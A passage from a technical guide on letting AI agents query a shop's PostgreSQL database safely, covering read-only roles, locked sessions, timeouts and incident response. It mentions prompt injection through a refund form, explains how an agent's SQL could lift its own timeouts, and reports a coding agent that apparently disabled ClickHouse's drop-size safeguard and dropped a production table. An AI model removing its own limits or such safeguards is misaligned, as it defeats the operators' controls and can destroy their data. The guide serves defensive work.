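The branch's clock is correct, but its data ends at midnight, so the query finds data for only nine of the 24 hours. If refunds arrive evenly, the agent will report a false drop of more than 60%. The tool server should give the agent the time the copy was made, and queries should use that time instead of `now()`.

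A new branch also contains every customer's address and purchase history. Neon can create branches with only the table definitions, which protects customers but leaves no data for answering a question about refunds. Masking keeps the rows but replaces private values with invented ones, which can distort results. If the shop gives every customer the same fake email address, the report on repeat purchases, which groups by email, will count them all as one buyer. If it shifts each refund date by a random number of days, last week's rise may disappear. An agent can't detect this from the query's result, so it needs a list of the masked columns and how the shop changed them.

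### Warehouses

A warehouse lets the shop copy only the columns it chooses out of production, such as order dates, products and refund reasons, and leave out names and addresses. Most warehouses also store each column separately. If the refund date and reason take about ten bytes each, counting refunds by reason reads 800 MB before compression, instead of the 8 GB that PostgreSQL has to scan.

The shop has to maintain the loading job, which itself either runs a long read on production or reads production's log. Many warehouses also charge by use, so a careless agent can run up a bill. Shen argues in *Analytics on the Reporting Replica* that past a certain volume, a reporting replica creates operational problems of its own, usually starting with canceled reports. Shen works for a company that sells an analytical database, but the ten-minute example shows how those cancellations happen. A shop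 with one 8 GB table probably doesn't need a warehouse for speed, though it may want one for privacy.

### A rule for choosing

The choice of server depends on how out of date the answer is allowed to be and how predictable the query is. A query is predictable if someone has checked its plan and it reads few rows whatever values the agent fills in, such as a query that looks up an order by its number.

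| The data may be | Predictable query | Query the agent writes itself |
|---|---|---|
| a second old at most | primary, or a replica after WAIT FOR | replica reserved for analysis, after WAIT FOR |
| a few minutes old | either replica | replica reserved for analysis |
| from last night | clone, branch or warehouse | clone, branch or warehouse |

If the reserved replica can't catch up in time, the agent should say how old the replica's data is rather than run the query on the primary. Buildkite found that even a routine report can cause trouble on the primary.

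An agent can also split its work between servers. Most of its queries only explore the data or try out part of the answer, so it could run those on last night's branch and send just the finished query to the replica. For the manager's original question, about refunds last week, it wouldn't need the replica.

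## Make the read-only restriction hold

Whichever server the shop chooses, something has to stop the agent from writing to the database. That restriction can be set in the model's instructions, in the tool server or in the database itself. The important difference is who can undo it, because the agent can do so in some of these places.

| Where the restriction is | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | the model, or anyone whose text it reads |
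| Filter on SQL text | anyone whose SQL the filter misjudges |
| Read-only as the role's default | the agent, with one command |
| Read-only transaction that the tool server opens for every statement | whoever maintains the tool server |
| SELECT-only role | administrators and table owners; a definer-rights function can make exceptions |
| Session locked as read-only | nobody until it ends, then whoever opens the next one |
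| Replica | whoever promotes it, including automatic failover |

### Instructions and text filters

Telling the model in its prompt not to write to the database doesn't prevent it from doing so. A customer could type something into the refund form that the model later reads and mistakes for a new instruction.

A text filter can refuse statements, but it has to recognize every one that could write, and the text of a query on a view may not show which functions the view calls. Filters in several tool servers, including Amazon's own for PostgreSQL, have failed to keep sessions read-only. In September 2026, AWS told users to upgrade the Amazon server to version 1.1.7 in two security bulletins published five days apart, *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) and *CVE-2026-87911* (2026).

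Both bulletins also recommend what AWS calls the strongest control, a dedicated PostgreSQL role with only the privileges the tool server needs. The database then enforces the limit no matter what SQL reaches it. For read-only use, AWS advises granting:

- CONNECT on the database;
- USAGE on the schemas the agent needs;
- SELECT on the tables there.

The tool server should never log in as a superuser or with the account that administers the whole server. According to AWS, such accounts bypass row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other people's sessions. The second flaw affected only installations where the tool server had an unusually powerful account, so a less powerful one would have protected them even without the upgrade. AWS still recommends keeping the filter as a second layer.

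### Who opens the transaction

AWS also advises administrators to "force read-only transactions at the role level". "Force" is too strong a word for PostgreSQL's own setting:

```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

Noah Misch, a PostgreSQL developer, wrote in July 2026 that this default only makes people type `BEGIN READ WRITE` instead of `BEGIN`, and compared it to an "are you sure?" prompt. It's still worth setting because it catches an UPDATE that a model writes by mistake.

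Marking a session read-only once doesn't help much either, because PostgreSQL sets the mode again at the start of every transaction (Sadipiralla, 2025, *is there any specific use of setting transaction_read_only GUC externally?*). The mode depends on the default setting and on whether the server is a replica. On a replica it is always read-only, so the agent can't change it there.

On a primary, the tool server gets a much stronger restriction by opening each transaction itself:

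```sql
BEGIN READ ONLY;
-- one statement from the agent
ROLLBACK;
```

This works only if the agent can't end the transaction and start another within the same call. PostgreSQL's extended query protocol prevents that by accepting only one statement per message. Some client libraries use this protocol only when a query has parameters, so the tool server's developer has to check which protocol theirs uses. Ending the transaction with ROLLBACK also undoes any settings the agent changed.

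### The PostgreSQL developers' debate

In *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows* (August 7, 2025), Arye, who works at the PostgreSQL company TigerData, asked PostgreSQL's developers for a read-only restriction that doesn't depend on the tool server's safeguards. People often want to give an agent an existing role and make only that connection read-only, because setting up a special role takes more work. An AI usually doesn't control how the connection is opened, but it may write the SQL that follows. If read-only mode were fixed when the connection opened, no later SQL could turn it off.

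Nobody replied on the mailing list for seven months. Then Andrei Lepikhov of pgEdge, another PostgreSQL company, suggested an extension called `pg_readonly`. It makes a whole server read-only, but Lepikhov thought it would be simple to adapt to single sessions. Lepikhov asked why anyone should change PostgreSQL itself if an extension could do the job with little effort.

Bruce Momjian, a longtime PostgreSQL developer, answered that this was "a fundamental feature the database should have by default". He wanted a per-session control that nobody could change afterwards, and guessed that PostgreSQL lacked one because few people had needed it before MCP.

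Peter Eisentraut objected on principle: "Read-only mode is a transaction property, not an access control system." A transaction's mode describes what that transaction will do, not what its user is allowed to do. Eisentraut argued that if the permissions governing users aren't good enough, the developers should improve them and keep them separate from transaction modes.

Andres Freund didn't think permissions could cover every need, and he is right about planned switches to another server, when an administrator may want to stop all writes for a few minutes while customers keep reading. Doing this with permissions would mean revoking them from everyone, waiting for that to take effect and then restoring them exactly as they were. But this case involves briefly freezing a whole server, so it doesn't show that an agent needs more than a role.

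Greg Sabino Mullane supported a server-wide switch but opposed one for single connections. He argued that anyone with an untrusted agent should create a role for it, and that if roles fall short, the developers should improve them. He also gave the debate's clearest definition of a write, which is anything that would change the output of `pg_dump` (PostgreSQL's export of a database). By that standard, taking an order number is a write, but setting a hint bit, holding a lock or adding load isn't.

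Two replies explained why a role might not be enough. Jelte Fennema-Nio pointed out that PostgreSQL has no simple way to create a read-only copy of an existing role and keep the two in step as permissions change. The person who wants the copy also often isn't allowed to create roles, so they need an administrator's help to give up their own write access. Fennema-Nio proposed a way to lock settings, so that a user could turn on read-only mode, lock it and hand the connection to the model.

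Isaac Morland doubted that a truly read-only copy of a role was possible even in principle, because once the role calls a definer-rights function, the session no longer runs with that role's permissions. Morland suggested that people want to pretend that one session is connected to a replica.

In his last message in the exchange, Momjian moved somewhat closer to Eisentraut's position. Per-user permissions now seemed to him like the right level of control, and creating a role seemed reasonable. But he wasn't sure that such a role is read-only enough, since it can create temporary tables and call definer-rights functions. PostgreSQL's permissions are designed for users who all deserve at least a minimum of trust, which may not be true of an agent.

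A SELECT-only role and a read-only transaction each cover a gap in the other. The role can't give itself permission to update `orders`, whatever kind of transaction it opens. The read-only transaction stops the INSERT inside `refund_total()`, even if the function runs with its owner's permissions. With both in place, the agent can still write if it opens a read/write transaction and then calls a function that runs with its owner's permissions. Locking the session to read-only or revoking the agent's right to call the function prevents this.

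### After March 2026

The overview of new features in PostgreSQL 19 doesn't mention a locked read-only session. In *"Freezing" per-role settings* (2010), developers had already discussed how to stop roles from changing some of their own settings, and David Fetter could see a case for locking read-only mode.

Other databases besides SQLite offer such a guarantee, although Lepikhov said in the debate that it was the only other one known to do so. In ClickHouse, a database for analysis, a session with `readonly` set to 1 can't change that setting back. Since version 23ai, Oracle has let administrators mark an account READ ONLY, which overrides any write privileges the account has. Manticore Search's *Security* describes a feature close to what Arye requested, which lets an administrator of this search engine set up a separate network address where every connection is read-only. An agent that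 writes only SQL can't choose which address the tool server uses.

For PostgreSQL, the work has continued in extensions. During the debate, Lepikhov published a small module called `safesession` that a connection pool can load at the start of a session. It relies on an existing rule that after its first snapshot, a transaction can switch from read/write to read-only but not back. The module makes every transaction read-only at that point, and not even a superuser can turn the module off before the session ends.

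pgEdge released the first test version of a larger extension, SafeSession, on August 21 and version 1.0 four days later, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Few people therefore have much experience with it. An administrator lists the restricted roles in the server's configuration. The extension then checks which role originally logged in, so calling a definer-rights function doesn't lift the restriction. This deals with Morland's objection. The restriction doesn't apply to superusers, which is another reason never to let a tool server log in as one.

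SafeSession at first blocked only the built-in functions on a list of forbidden ones. But PostgreSQL has hundreds of volatile built-in functions, and pgEdge found that the list covered only a small fraction of them. The extension now blocks all volatile built-in functions except a short list of harmless ones, such as `random()`. A text filter in a tool server should likewise block these functions unless they are on a list of allowed ones.

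SafeSession blocks `pg_blocking_pids()`, so an agent that watches for lock waits can't run the query that shows which sessions are blocking others. The shop would have to give that agent a different role. SafeSession also has to load when PostgreSQL starts, so customers of a hosted service can use it only if their provider offers it.

### Read-only sessions in Cloud SQL

Google built its own version into Cloud SQL, its hosted database service. Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL release notes* (2026) announced it on April 23, a month after the debate, and called it "non-circumventable". Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a setting with three values:

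- `off`, the default, allows writes.
- `on` makes the session read-only, but anyone using the session can turn it off again.
- `locked` makes the session read-only until it ends.

Only `locked` is any use against an agent that writes its own SQL. The tool server can put it in the connection string, or an administrator can apply it to every future session of a role:

```sql
ALTER USER shop_agent SET cloudsql_session_read_only = 'locked';
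```

One advantage of the connection string is that the connection fails if the server is too old to support the setting, so the tool server can't end up with a writable session by accident.

The restriction stops the session from getting new transaction IDs. PostgreSQL needs one to insert, change or delete a row, to create a table and to lock a row for FOR UPDATE. Without an ID, all of these fail, regardless of the role's permissions or whose permissions a function uses. This is stricter than an ordinary read-only transaction, which can still get an ID sometimes. A transaction that has already started writing when the restriction is applied can continue until it ends, so the tool server should apply the restriction before doing anything else in the session.

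Some side effects, such as ending another session or promoting a replica, don't need a transaction ID. Google Cloud therefore also blocks every volatile function written in C or built into PostgreSQL, user-written functions in procedural languages such as PL/pgSQL, and all foreign data wrappers, including `postgres_fdw`.

These rules also forbid a good deal of harmless work. For the shop, the losses would include:

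- any read of `parcels`, because it is a foreign table;
- a PL/pgSQL function that only adds up refunds;
- `SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY random() LIMIT 100`, a common way to take a sample, because `random()` is volatile;
- the query for blocked sessions, as with SafeSession.

An administrator can restore much of this with an extension called `google_read_only_session`, which allows the built-in functions that Google considers safe and functions written in PL/pgSQL. A write inside one of these functions still fails because it has no ID. Administrators can also allow or deny individual functions. After installing another extension, they have to drop and recreate `google_read_only_session` so that it covers the new functions. Google Cloud describes no similar exception for foreign data wrappers, so questions about parcels would have to be answered another way.

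### A role for the shop's agent

Every PostgreSQL server supports a SELECT-only role, and the shop should have one whatever else it uses. Arye mentioned `pg_read_all_data`, a built-in role whose members can read every table. It's convenient, but it would also let the agent read any table of password-reset codes that a developer adds later. Granting SELECT on each table by name takes longer, but the agent then can't read new tables until someone grants it access.

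In this script, `shop_app` is the application's role and `shop_owner` is the role that developers use to create tables and functions. An administrator should try the script on a test copy of the database first.

```sql
BEGIN;

-- Keep what the application needs
GRANT TEMPORARY ON DATABASE shop TO shop_app;
GRANT EXECUTE ON ALL ROUTINES IN SCHEMA public TO shop_app;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE shop_owner
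  GRANT EXECUTE ON ROUTINES TO shop_app;

-- Remove what every role gets by default
REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE TEMPORARY ON DATABASE shop FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL ROUTINES IN SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE shop_owner
  REVOKE EXECUTE ON ROUTINES FROM PUBLIC;

-- Create the agent's role
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
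GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO shop_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, products TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, country, created_at) ON customers TO shop_agent;

COMMIT;
```

The second group of statements removes permissions from PUBLIC that `shop_agent` would otherwise inherit. This resolves both of Momjian's doubts, because the agent can no longer create temporary tables or call the shop's functions. Other roles lose these permissions too, so the administrator has to check whether any of them, such as a role for nightly jobs, needs the same grants as `shop_app`. Extensions in the `public` schema are easy to overlook, but if one adds a search operator, the agent needs permission to execute the function behind it.

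The statement about future functions names no schema because revoking a general permission within a single schema does nothing, since PostgreSQL adds a schema's default permissions to the general ones.

The last grant lets the agent read three columns of `customers`. `SELECT * FROM customers` now fails, and so does the report on repeat purchases, because it groups by email address. The agent can group by `customer_id` instead and get the same counts without seeing anyone's email address. The tool server should tell the model which columns it may read, or the model will waste queries on columns it can't.

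The script doesn't mention sequences, because a new role can't advance any. It gives the agent no access to `parcels` either. If the agent needs that table, the administrator can grant SELECT on it and choose which account `postgres_fdw` uses on the warehouse's server:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON parcels TO shop_agent;
CREATE USER MAPPING FOR shop_agent SERVER warehouse
  OPTIONS (user 'parcel_reader', password '...');
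```

The warehouse's administrator should set up `parcel_reader` the same way as `shop_agent`, including the read-only default. That default is especially useful if the shop runs PostgreSQL 18 or older, where `postgres_fdw` uses the remote account's default to decide whether a transaction is read-only. If the developers add the explicit READ WRITE request that Fujii found missing in version 19, a read/write transaction on the shop's server will override the warehouse's default, and only the permissions of `parcel_reader` will prevent writes.

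Testing the role takes some care. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL rejects an UPDATE because of the mode before it checks the permissions, so a test can pass even if somebody has granted the agent too much. The tester should log in to the test copy as `shop_agent`, turn the default off and run each statement separately:

```sql
SET default_transaction_read_only = off;
UPDATE orders SET refund_reason = refund_reason WHERE id = 1001;
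SELECT id FROM orders WHERE id = 1001 FOR UPDATE;
SELECT nextval('orders_id_seq');
CREATE TEMPORARY TABLE scratch (id integer);
SELECT refund_total('2026-11-23');
```

Everything after the first line should fail with a "permission denied" error.

The role can still call some built-in functions, including the advisory lock functions and `pg_terminate_backend()`. Giving each agent its own role prevents agents from using `pg_terminate_backend()` to disconnect each other.

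### Which safeguard stops which effect

The table below considers each safeguard separately. In it, the tool server opens the read-only transaction under the application's account, and the SELECT-only role can open read/write transactions. The prompt has no column because it can discourage all six effects but can't prevent any of them.

At least one safeguard stops each of the first five effects, and combining the role with the tool server's read-only transaction stops most of them. The sixth is a join that runs for 20 minutes and writes nothing, so a restriction on writing doesn't block it. Even under SafeSession, the agent may raise its own `work_mem` and make the same join use more memory. Running the join on a replica moves the work to another machine but doesn't reduce it.

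| Effect | Text filter | Read-only transaction | SELECT-only role | Locked Cloud SQL session | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `nextval()` takes an order number | stops it if the name is visible | stops it | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| `refund_total()` writes with its owner's permissions | stops it only if it knows the name | stops it | allows it, unless the role can't execute the function | stops it | stops it |
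| FOR UPDATE locks an order | stops it if the words are visible | stops it | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| `pg_terminate_backend()` ends another session | stops it if the name is visible | allows it | allows it only within the same role | stops it | allows it, but only on the replica |
| Reading a foreign table causes a remote write | misses it | stops it from version 19 | depends on the remote account | stops it, along with every other read of the table | stops it from version 19 |
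| A join runs for 20 minutes | allows it | allows it | allows it | allows it | allows it on another machine |

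## Set limits and stop a query that does harm

Restrictions on writing don't stop a join that runs for 20 minutes. PostgreSQL can cancel it after 30 seconds, but only if someone has set that limit. Nearly all the limits that would protect the shop are off by default.

### One limit for each kind of harm

"Off" in this table means that the setting exists but does nothing until somebody gives it a value.

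| What it limits | PostgreSQL | MySQL | SQL Server | ClickHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of a statement | `statement_timeout`, off | `max_execution_time`, off | none on the server; each client sets its own | `max_execution_time`, off |
| Waiting time for a lock | `lock_timeout`, off | 50 seconds for a row, a year for a table's structure | `LOCK_TIMEOUT`, off | `lock_acquire_timeout`, 120 seconds |
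| Length of a transaction | `transaction_timeout`, off | none | none | has no ordinary transactions |
| Idle time inside a transaction | `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout`, off | `wait_timeout`, 8 hours, for any idle connection | none | has no ordinary transactions |
| Temporary files | `temp_file_limit`, off | none per query | `GROUP_MAX_TEMPDB_DATA_MB`, off, new in the 2025 version | `max_temporary_data_on_disk_size_for_query`, off |
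| Simultaneous work per account or group | `CONNECTION LIMIT`, off | `MAX_USER_CONNECTIONS`, off | `GROUP_MAX_REQUESTS`, off | `max_concurrent_queries_for_user`, off |
| Number of queries over time | none | `MAX_QUERIES_PER_HOUR`, off | none | quotas, off |

PostgreSQL's **statement timeout** starts counting when the command reaches the server, so it includes time spent waiting for a lock, according to *Client Connection Defaults*. Crunchy Data's *Control Runaway Postgres Queries With Statement Timeout* calls 30 or 60 seconds a sane default for a whole database. MySQL's version applies only to SELECT statements and is set in milliseconds, according to makandra's *Timeouts for long-running SQL queries*. ClickHouse's setting has the same name as MySQL's but is set in seconds, so copying a value of 30000 from MySQL would let queries run for more than eight hours.

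A **lock timeout** matters more for the developers than for the agent, because a waiting schema change holds up every query queued behind it. Bytebase's *postgres timeout* sets a 10-second limit for the role that changes table structures. That is too long for the shop, whose connection pool would run out after half a second. A limit of 400 milliseconds with several retries would suit it better.

**Transaction timeouts.** An agent can run a hundred quick statements in one transaction without reaching `statement_timeout`, and the transaction holds its table locks until it ends. `transaction_timeout` ends the session if the whole transaction runs too long. `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` ends it if the open transaction sits idle too long, for example while the agent waits for the model's output. PostgreSQL ignores either of the other two timeouts if `transaction_timeout` is set to the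 same length or shorter.

**Temporary files.** `temp_file_limit` applies to each process, according to postgresqlco.nf's *temp file limit*. Parallel workers are separate processes, so a query with two of them can use up to three times the limit. CYBERTEC suggests setting it to a few gigabytes on a shared system, with enough room for legitimate reports. AWS recommends estimating the value from the server's log of temporary files.

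**Connections.** A connection limit on the agent's role keeps it from using up all the connections PostgreSQL allows, and a separate pool keeps it from taking connections from the checkout. GitLab's *Postgresql troubleshooting* describes separate pools for the website and background jobs. In its example, 2,013 client connections share 225 connections to PostgreSQL.

### What a 30-second timeout still permits

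Suppose the shop sets a 30-second statement timeout and no other limit, and 26 agents each send a query that runs for 29 seconds. PostgreSQL cancels none of them. Together the queries use 754 seconds of database time and 26 connections, and all the agents can start again a second later.

One agent might do the same alone if its tool server accepts several statements in one message. PostgreSQL applies its statement timeout to each statement separately, so 26 of them could run for 12 minutes and 34 seconds. A 60-second transaction timeout would end the session during the third statement, because statements sent together normally share a transaction.

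A quota on queries per minute doesn't limit how many run at once. Altinity's *Is It Safe?* sets up a read-only ClickHouse role with at most four threads and 60 seconds per query, and 100 queries per minute. Altinity, which sells ClickHouse services, writes that an agent with this role can't flood the system. But if each query runs for the full minute, 100 can run at once, on up to 400 threads, so the role also needs a limit on simultaneous queries.

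### Limits that the agent can lift

Altinity also describes a coding agent that dropped a production table on June 3. ClickHouse has a size limit meant to prevent this, but the agent appears to have first removed it by setting `max_table_size_to_drop` to zero.

In PostgreSQL, every session can change its own timeouts with SET, or from inside a SELECT with `set_config()`. A role can also change its own defaults for later sessions:

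```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET statement_timeout = 0;
```

A query can't lift its own timeout with `set_config()` or ALTER ROLE if the tool server runs each statement in its own READ ONLY transaction and rolls it back. PostgreSQL has already started the statement's timer by the time `set_config()` runs, and the rollback restores the old value. PostgreSQL also rejects ALTER ROLE in a read-only transaction. But if one transaction holds several statements, the first can lift the timeouts for the rest. The tool server should therefore do its own timing and cancel anything that overruns.

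The agent can't raise its role's connection limit or `temp_file_limit`, which only superusers and roles with a special privilege can change. In ClickHouse, a session with `readonly` set to 1 can't change any settings. In MySQL, however, a hint in a SELECT can override the time limit for that query.

### A configuration for the shop's agents

Suppose the shop's 30 agents share the role `shop_agent` and query the replica reserved for analysis, which has 100 GB of free disk. A superuser runs this on the primary, and the replica copies it:

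```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_agent CONNECTION LIMIT 5;
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET statement_timeout = '30s';
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET transaction_timeout = '60s';
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '5s';
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET client_connection_check_interval = '5s';
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET max_parallel_workers_per_gather = 0;
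ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET temp_file_limit = '4GB';
```

| Limit | Reason | Can the agent's SQL change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds per statement | a full scan of `orders` takes 20 | yes |
| 2 seconds per lock | a read normally waits only for a schema change, and can try again later | yes |
| 60 seconds per transaction | leaves room for a few counts from one snapshot | yes |
| 5 seconds idle | the tool server sends the next statement at once | yes |
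| check the client every 5 seconds | stops a query after its tool server has disconnected | yes |
| no parallel workers | one query gets one core and one allowance of temporary files | yes |
| 4 GB of temporary files | five queries can use at most 20 GB | no |
| 5 connections | keeps most of the disk and processor free for analysts | no |
| 40 queries and 3 minutes of database time per question | agents average about 13 queries, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed nearly 39 calls on its hardest question | no, the tool server counts |

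The agents will notice the five-connection limit most. If they send 390 queries of 20 seconds each, the work takes 26 minutes instead of about five. If the average query takes one second, the work takes 78 seconds. *AI Read-Only Database Access*, an unsigned note on connecting Claude to PostgreSQL, also uses a 30-second limit and five connections, but doesn't explain why.

Some legitimate work will exceed these limits. The report on repeat purchases may need more than 4 GB of temporary files, and a four-hour report will exceed the time limit. Both can run on last night's branch under a second role with looser limits.

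Role settings apply only to sessions that start after the change, so the administrator has to restart the tool server's connection pool. If the shop later gives each agent its own role, PostgreSQL will count connections for each role separately, and the pool will have to enforce the limit on total connections.

### When the service slows

The administrator on call needs an account prepared in advance. According to PostgreSQL's *The Cumulative Statistics System*, an ordinary role sees full details only of its own sessions. Membership in `pg_read_all_stats` lets the account see details of other roles' sessions, and membership in `pg_signal_backend` lets it cancel their queries, except those of superusers. PostgreSQL reserves three connections for superusers by default, so a superuser can still log in when all ordinary connections are in use.

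**1. The administrator pauses the agents at the tool server.** This prevents them from retrying a query that the administrator is about to cancel, though the manager waits a little longer for an answer. Disabling the role's login on the primary is less reliable because, if a query is holding up changes on the replica, the login change will be delayed too.

**2. List the oldest transactions.**

```sql
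SELECT pid, usename, application_name, state,
       wait_event_type, wait_event,
       now() - xact_start  AS transaction_age,
       now() - query_start AS query_age,
       left(query, 80)     AS query
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE backend_type = 'client backend' AND state <> 'idle'
ORDER BY xact_start;
```

`usename` shows the role, which identifies the agents. `application_name` can identify the task, but a session can change it, so the role is more reliable. For a session that is "idle in transaction", `query` shows the last statement, which has already finished. An active session whose wait type is "Lock" is waiting for another session, and one whose wait event is "BuffileWrite" is probably writing temporary files.

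This query should run outside a transaction. Inside one, PostgreSQL keeps showing the sessions as they were when the transaction first read them, so the administrator could cancel a query and still see it listed as running.

**3. Find who is blocking whom.**

```sql
SELECT w.pid AS waiting, b.pid AS blocker, b.usename,
       b.application_name, b.state, now() - b.xact_start AS open_for
FROM pg_stat_activity w
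CROSS JOIN LATERAL unnest(pg_blocking_pids(w.pid)) AS x(pid)
JOIN pg_stat_activity b ON b.pid = x.pid
WHERE w.wait_event_type = 'Lock';
```

The session to look for blocks others but isn't waiting itself. Unlike the earlier query for lock queues, this one calls `pg_blocking_pids()` only for waiting sessions, because each call briefly locks the whole table of locks. In *#PostgresMarathon 2-007*, Samokhvalov (2025) called it repeatedly for every session during a test on a laptop, and the average SELECT slowed from 0.459 to 0.505 milliseconds, about 10%. Samokhvalov considers that acceptable for good lock analysis, but warns that the slowdown could be greater on a large server with hundreds of active sessions.

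**4. Cancel the query.**

```sql
SELECT pid, pg_cancel_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'shop_agent' AND state = 'active'
  AND now() - query_start > interval '20 seconds';
```

The command that rescued MIT Learn selected sessions by age without filtering by role, so on another server it might also have ended a backup. A result of "true" means only that PostgreSQL sent the signal, according to Crunchy Data's *System Administration Functions*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual. The administrator should therefore list the sessions again a few seconds later to check that they have ended.

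**5. End the session if canceling isn't enough.** A session that is idle in a transaction has no query to cancel, but it still holds its locks. `SELECT pg_terminate_backend(48213, 5000)` ends session 48213 and waits up to five seconds, returning true only if the process has stopped. Ending the session also releases session-level advisory locks, which canceling a query doesn't.

**6. Confirm recovery with a write.** GitLab's guide warns that a server with a full disk may keep answering reads while every write fails. It suggests `SELECT txid_current()`, which makes PostgreSQL record a transaction. The administrator should also watch the disk's queue and the checkout's response times for a while. At MIT Learn, someone reported the site back up nearly an hour before the disk recovered. On a replica, this shows how much log it has received but not yet applied:

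```sql
SELECT pg_wal_lsn_diff(pg_last_wal_receive_lsn(),
                       pg_last_wal_replay_lsn()) AS bytes_to_apply;
```

The symptoms usually suggest where to start:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sessions wait for locks while the processor is quiet | a schema change waiting behind a long read or an open transaction | the query in step 3 | cancel the schema change or the read |
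| Writes fail with "No space left on device" | temporary files, or log kept for a replica or an unused slot | `pg_ls_tmpdir()`, then `pg_replication_slots` | cancel the query; drop a slot only if nobody needs it |
| Applications can't get a connection | slow queries or open transactions holding connections | sessions by role and state | cancel the agents' queries |
| The replica falls behind | a long query there, or a burst of writes on the primary | the replica's oldest queries and the primary's log volume | wait, then cancel the query if the lag persists |
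| Tables grow and dead row versions increase | an old snapshot on the primary or a replica, an unused slot, or more updates than vacuum can handle | the age of `backend_xmin`, on every server | end the old transaction |

### Agents that diagnose databases

If the shop asks an agent why the checkout is slow, the agent will send more queries to a server that is already slow. It may count the rows in `orders`, which takes 20 seconds even under normal load, or run the slow query again under EXPLAIN ANALYZE. It could also poll for locks every second. If it logs in as `shop_agent`, it competes for the same five connections and can't see other roles' queries. A separate monitoring role with one connection and no right to read the shop's tables avoids most of these problems.

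*DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find and repair such problems. Each of its 454 test cases was a running PostgreSQL or MySQL database with a fault. The agents had administrator rights, and most could take up to 20 steps. The repair counted for 70% of the score and the written diagnosis for the rest. Restoring normal speed earned 80 of the 100 repair points, and an agent could earn more only by making the workload faster than normal.

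The best agent used GPT-6 Astra and scored 56.24. Agents built the same way on four other models scored between 42 and 45. An agent that restored normal speed every time and wrote perfect diagnoses would have scored 86. Agents would probably do better on ordinary incidents, because the researchers chose cases on which an agent using the older o3 model had done worst.

The researchers sorted the cases in which the best agent failed to restore the workload to roughly normal speed. In 56% of them, the workload ran again but remained more than 20% slower than before. The agents tended to fix the main cause and stop without checking the whole workload.

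In one case that closely resembles the shop's lock queue, an uncommitted transaction blocked a schema change, and readers queued behind it. Meanwhile, four clients kept sending bulk updates and eight ran heavy analysis. The agent inspected the locks and ended sessions, but the clients reconnected. It spent four of its ten steps on sessions without dealing with the programs submitting the updates. A human database administrator who reviewed the case said that ending active sessions risked disrupting other people's work and that the agent should have traced the updates to their source.

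For now, the shop's diagnosing agent should be able to recommend cancelling a query but not cancel it. A person can approve the cancellation in seconds, and may know, for example, that the suspicious session is running the monthly payroll.

### What to tell the agent after a refusal

When a query times out, PostgreSQL returns only "canceling statement due to statement timeout". From this, an agent can't tell whether the server was busy or the query was too large, so it may simply try again. The tool server knows more, especially if it requested the plan beforehand, and can return something like this:

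```json
{
  "error": "Stopped after 30 seconds. The query is no longer running.",
  "cause": "refund_reason has no index, so PostgreSQL was reading all 40 million orders.",
  "next": "Filter on created_at, which has an index, one month at a time. For a whole year, use the server 'last_night'.",
  "repeat": "The tool server will refuse the same query for 10 minutes.",
  "left": "31 queries and 95 seconds of database time"
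}
```

An ordinary program can write this from the query plan and a list of indexes. It should suggest only filters that would reduce the work. If `created_at` had no index, PostgreSQL would still read the whole table to find one month of rows.

Narrowing the query isn't always the right response. PostgreSQL attaches a code to each error, which lets the tool server give different advice:

| Error | Code | What the agent should do |
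|---|---|---|
| Statement timeout | 57014 | narrow the query or use another server |
| Canceled by an administrator | 57014 | stop and report it |
| Lock timeout | 55P03 | wait a minute, then repeat the same query once |
| Conflict with changes on a replica | 40001 | repeat once, then try a shorter query |
| Temporary files over the limit | 53400 | sort or group fewer rows |
| Too many connections | 53300 | wait, and send one query at a time |
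| Permission denied | 42501 | use the listed tables and columns, or ask a person |

A timeout and an administrator's cancellation share an error code, so the tool server has to read the error text to tell them apart. An agent that mistakes a cancellation for a timeout might rewrite the query and cause the same problem again. When the quota runs out, the agent should give the manager what it has found so far and say what is missing.

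Altinity's demonstration gives some evidence that specific errors help. When a user with limited access asked Claude about a table called `raw.orders`, ClickHouse returned an error identifying the missing privilege. Claude then looked up what the account could see, explained the restriction and offered to use another table. This was one conversation in a vendor's blog post, and Altinity also calls language models "persistent and clever". The tool server should therefore refuse repeated queries rather than rely on the agent to follow the advice in an error message.
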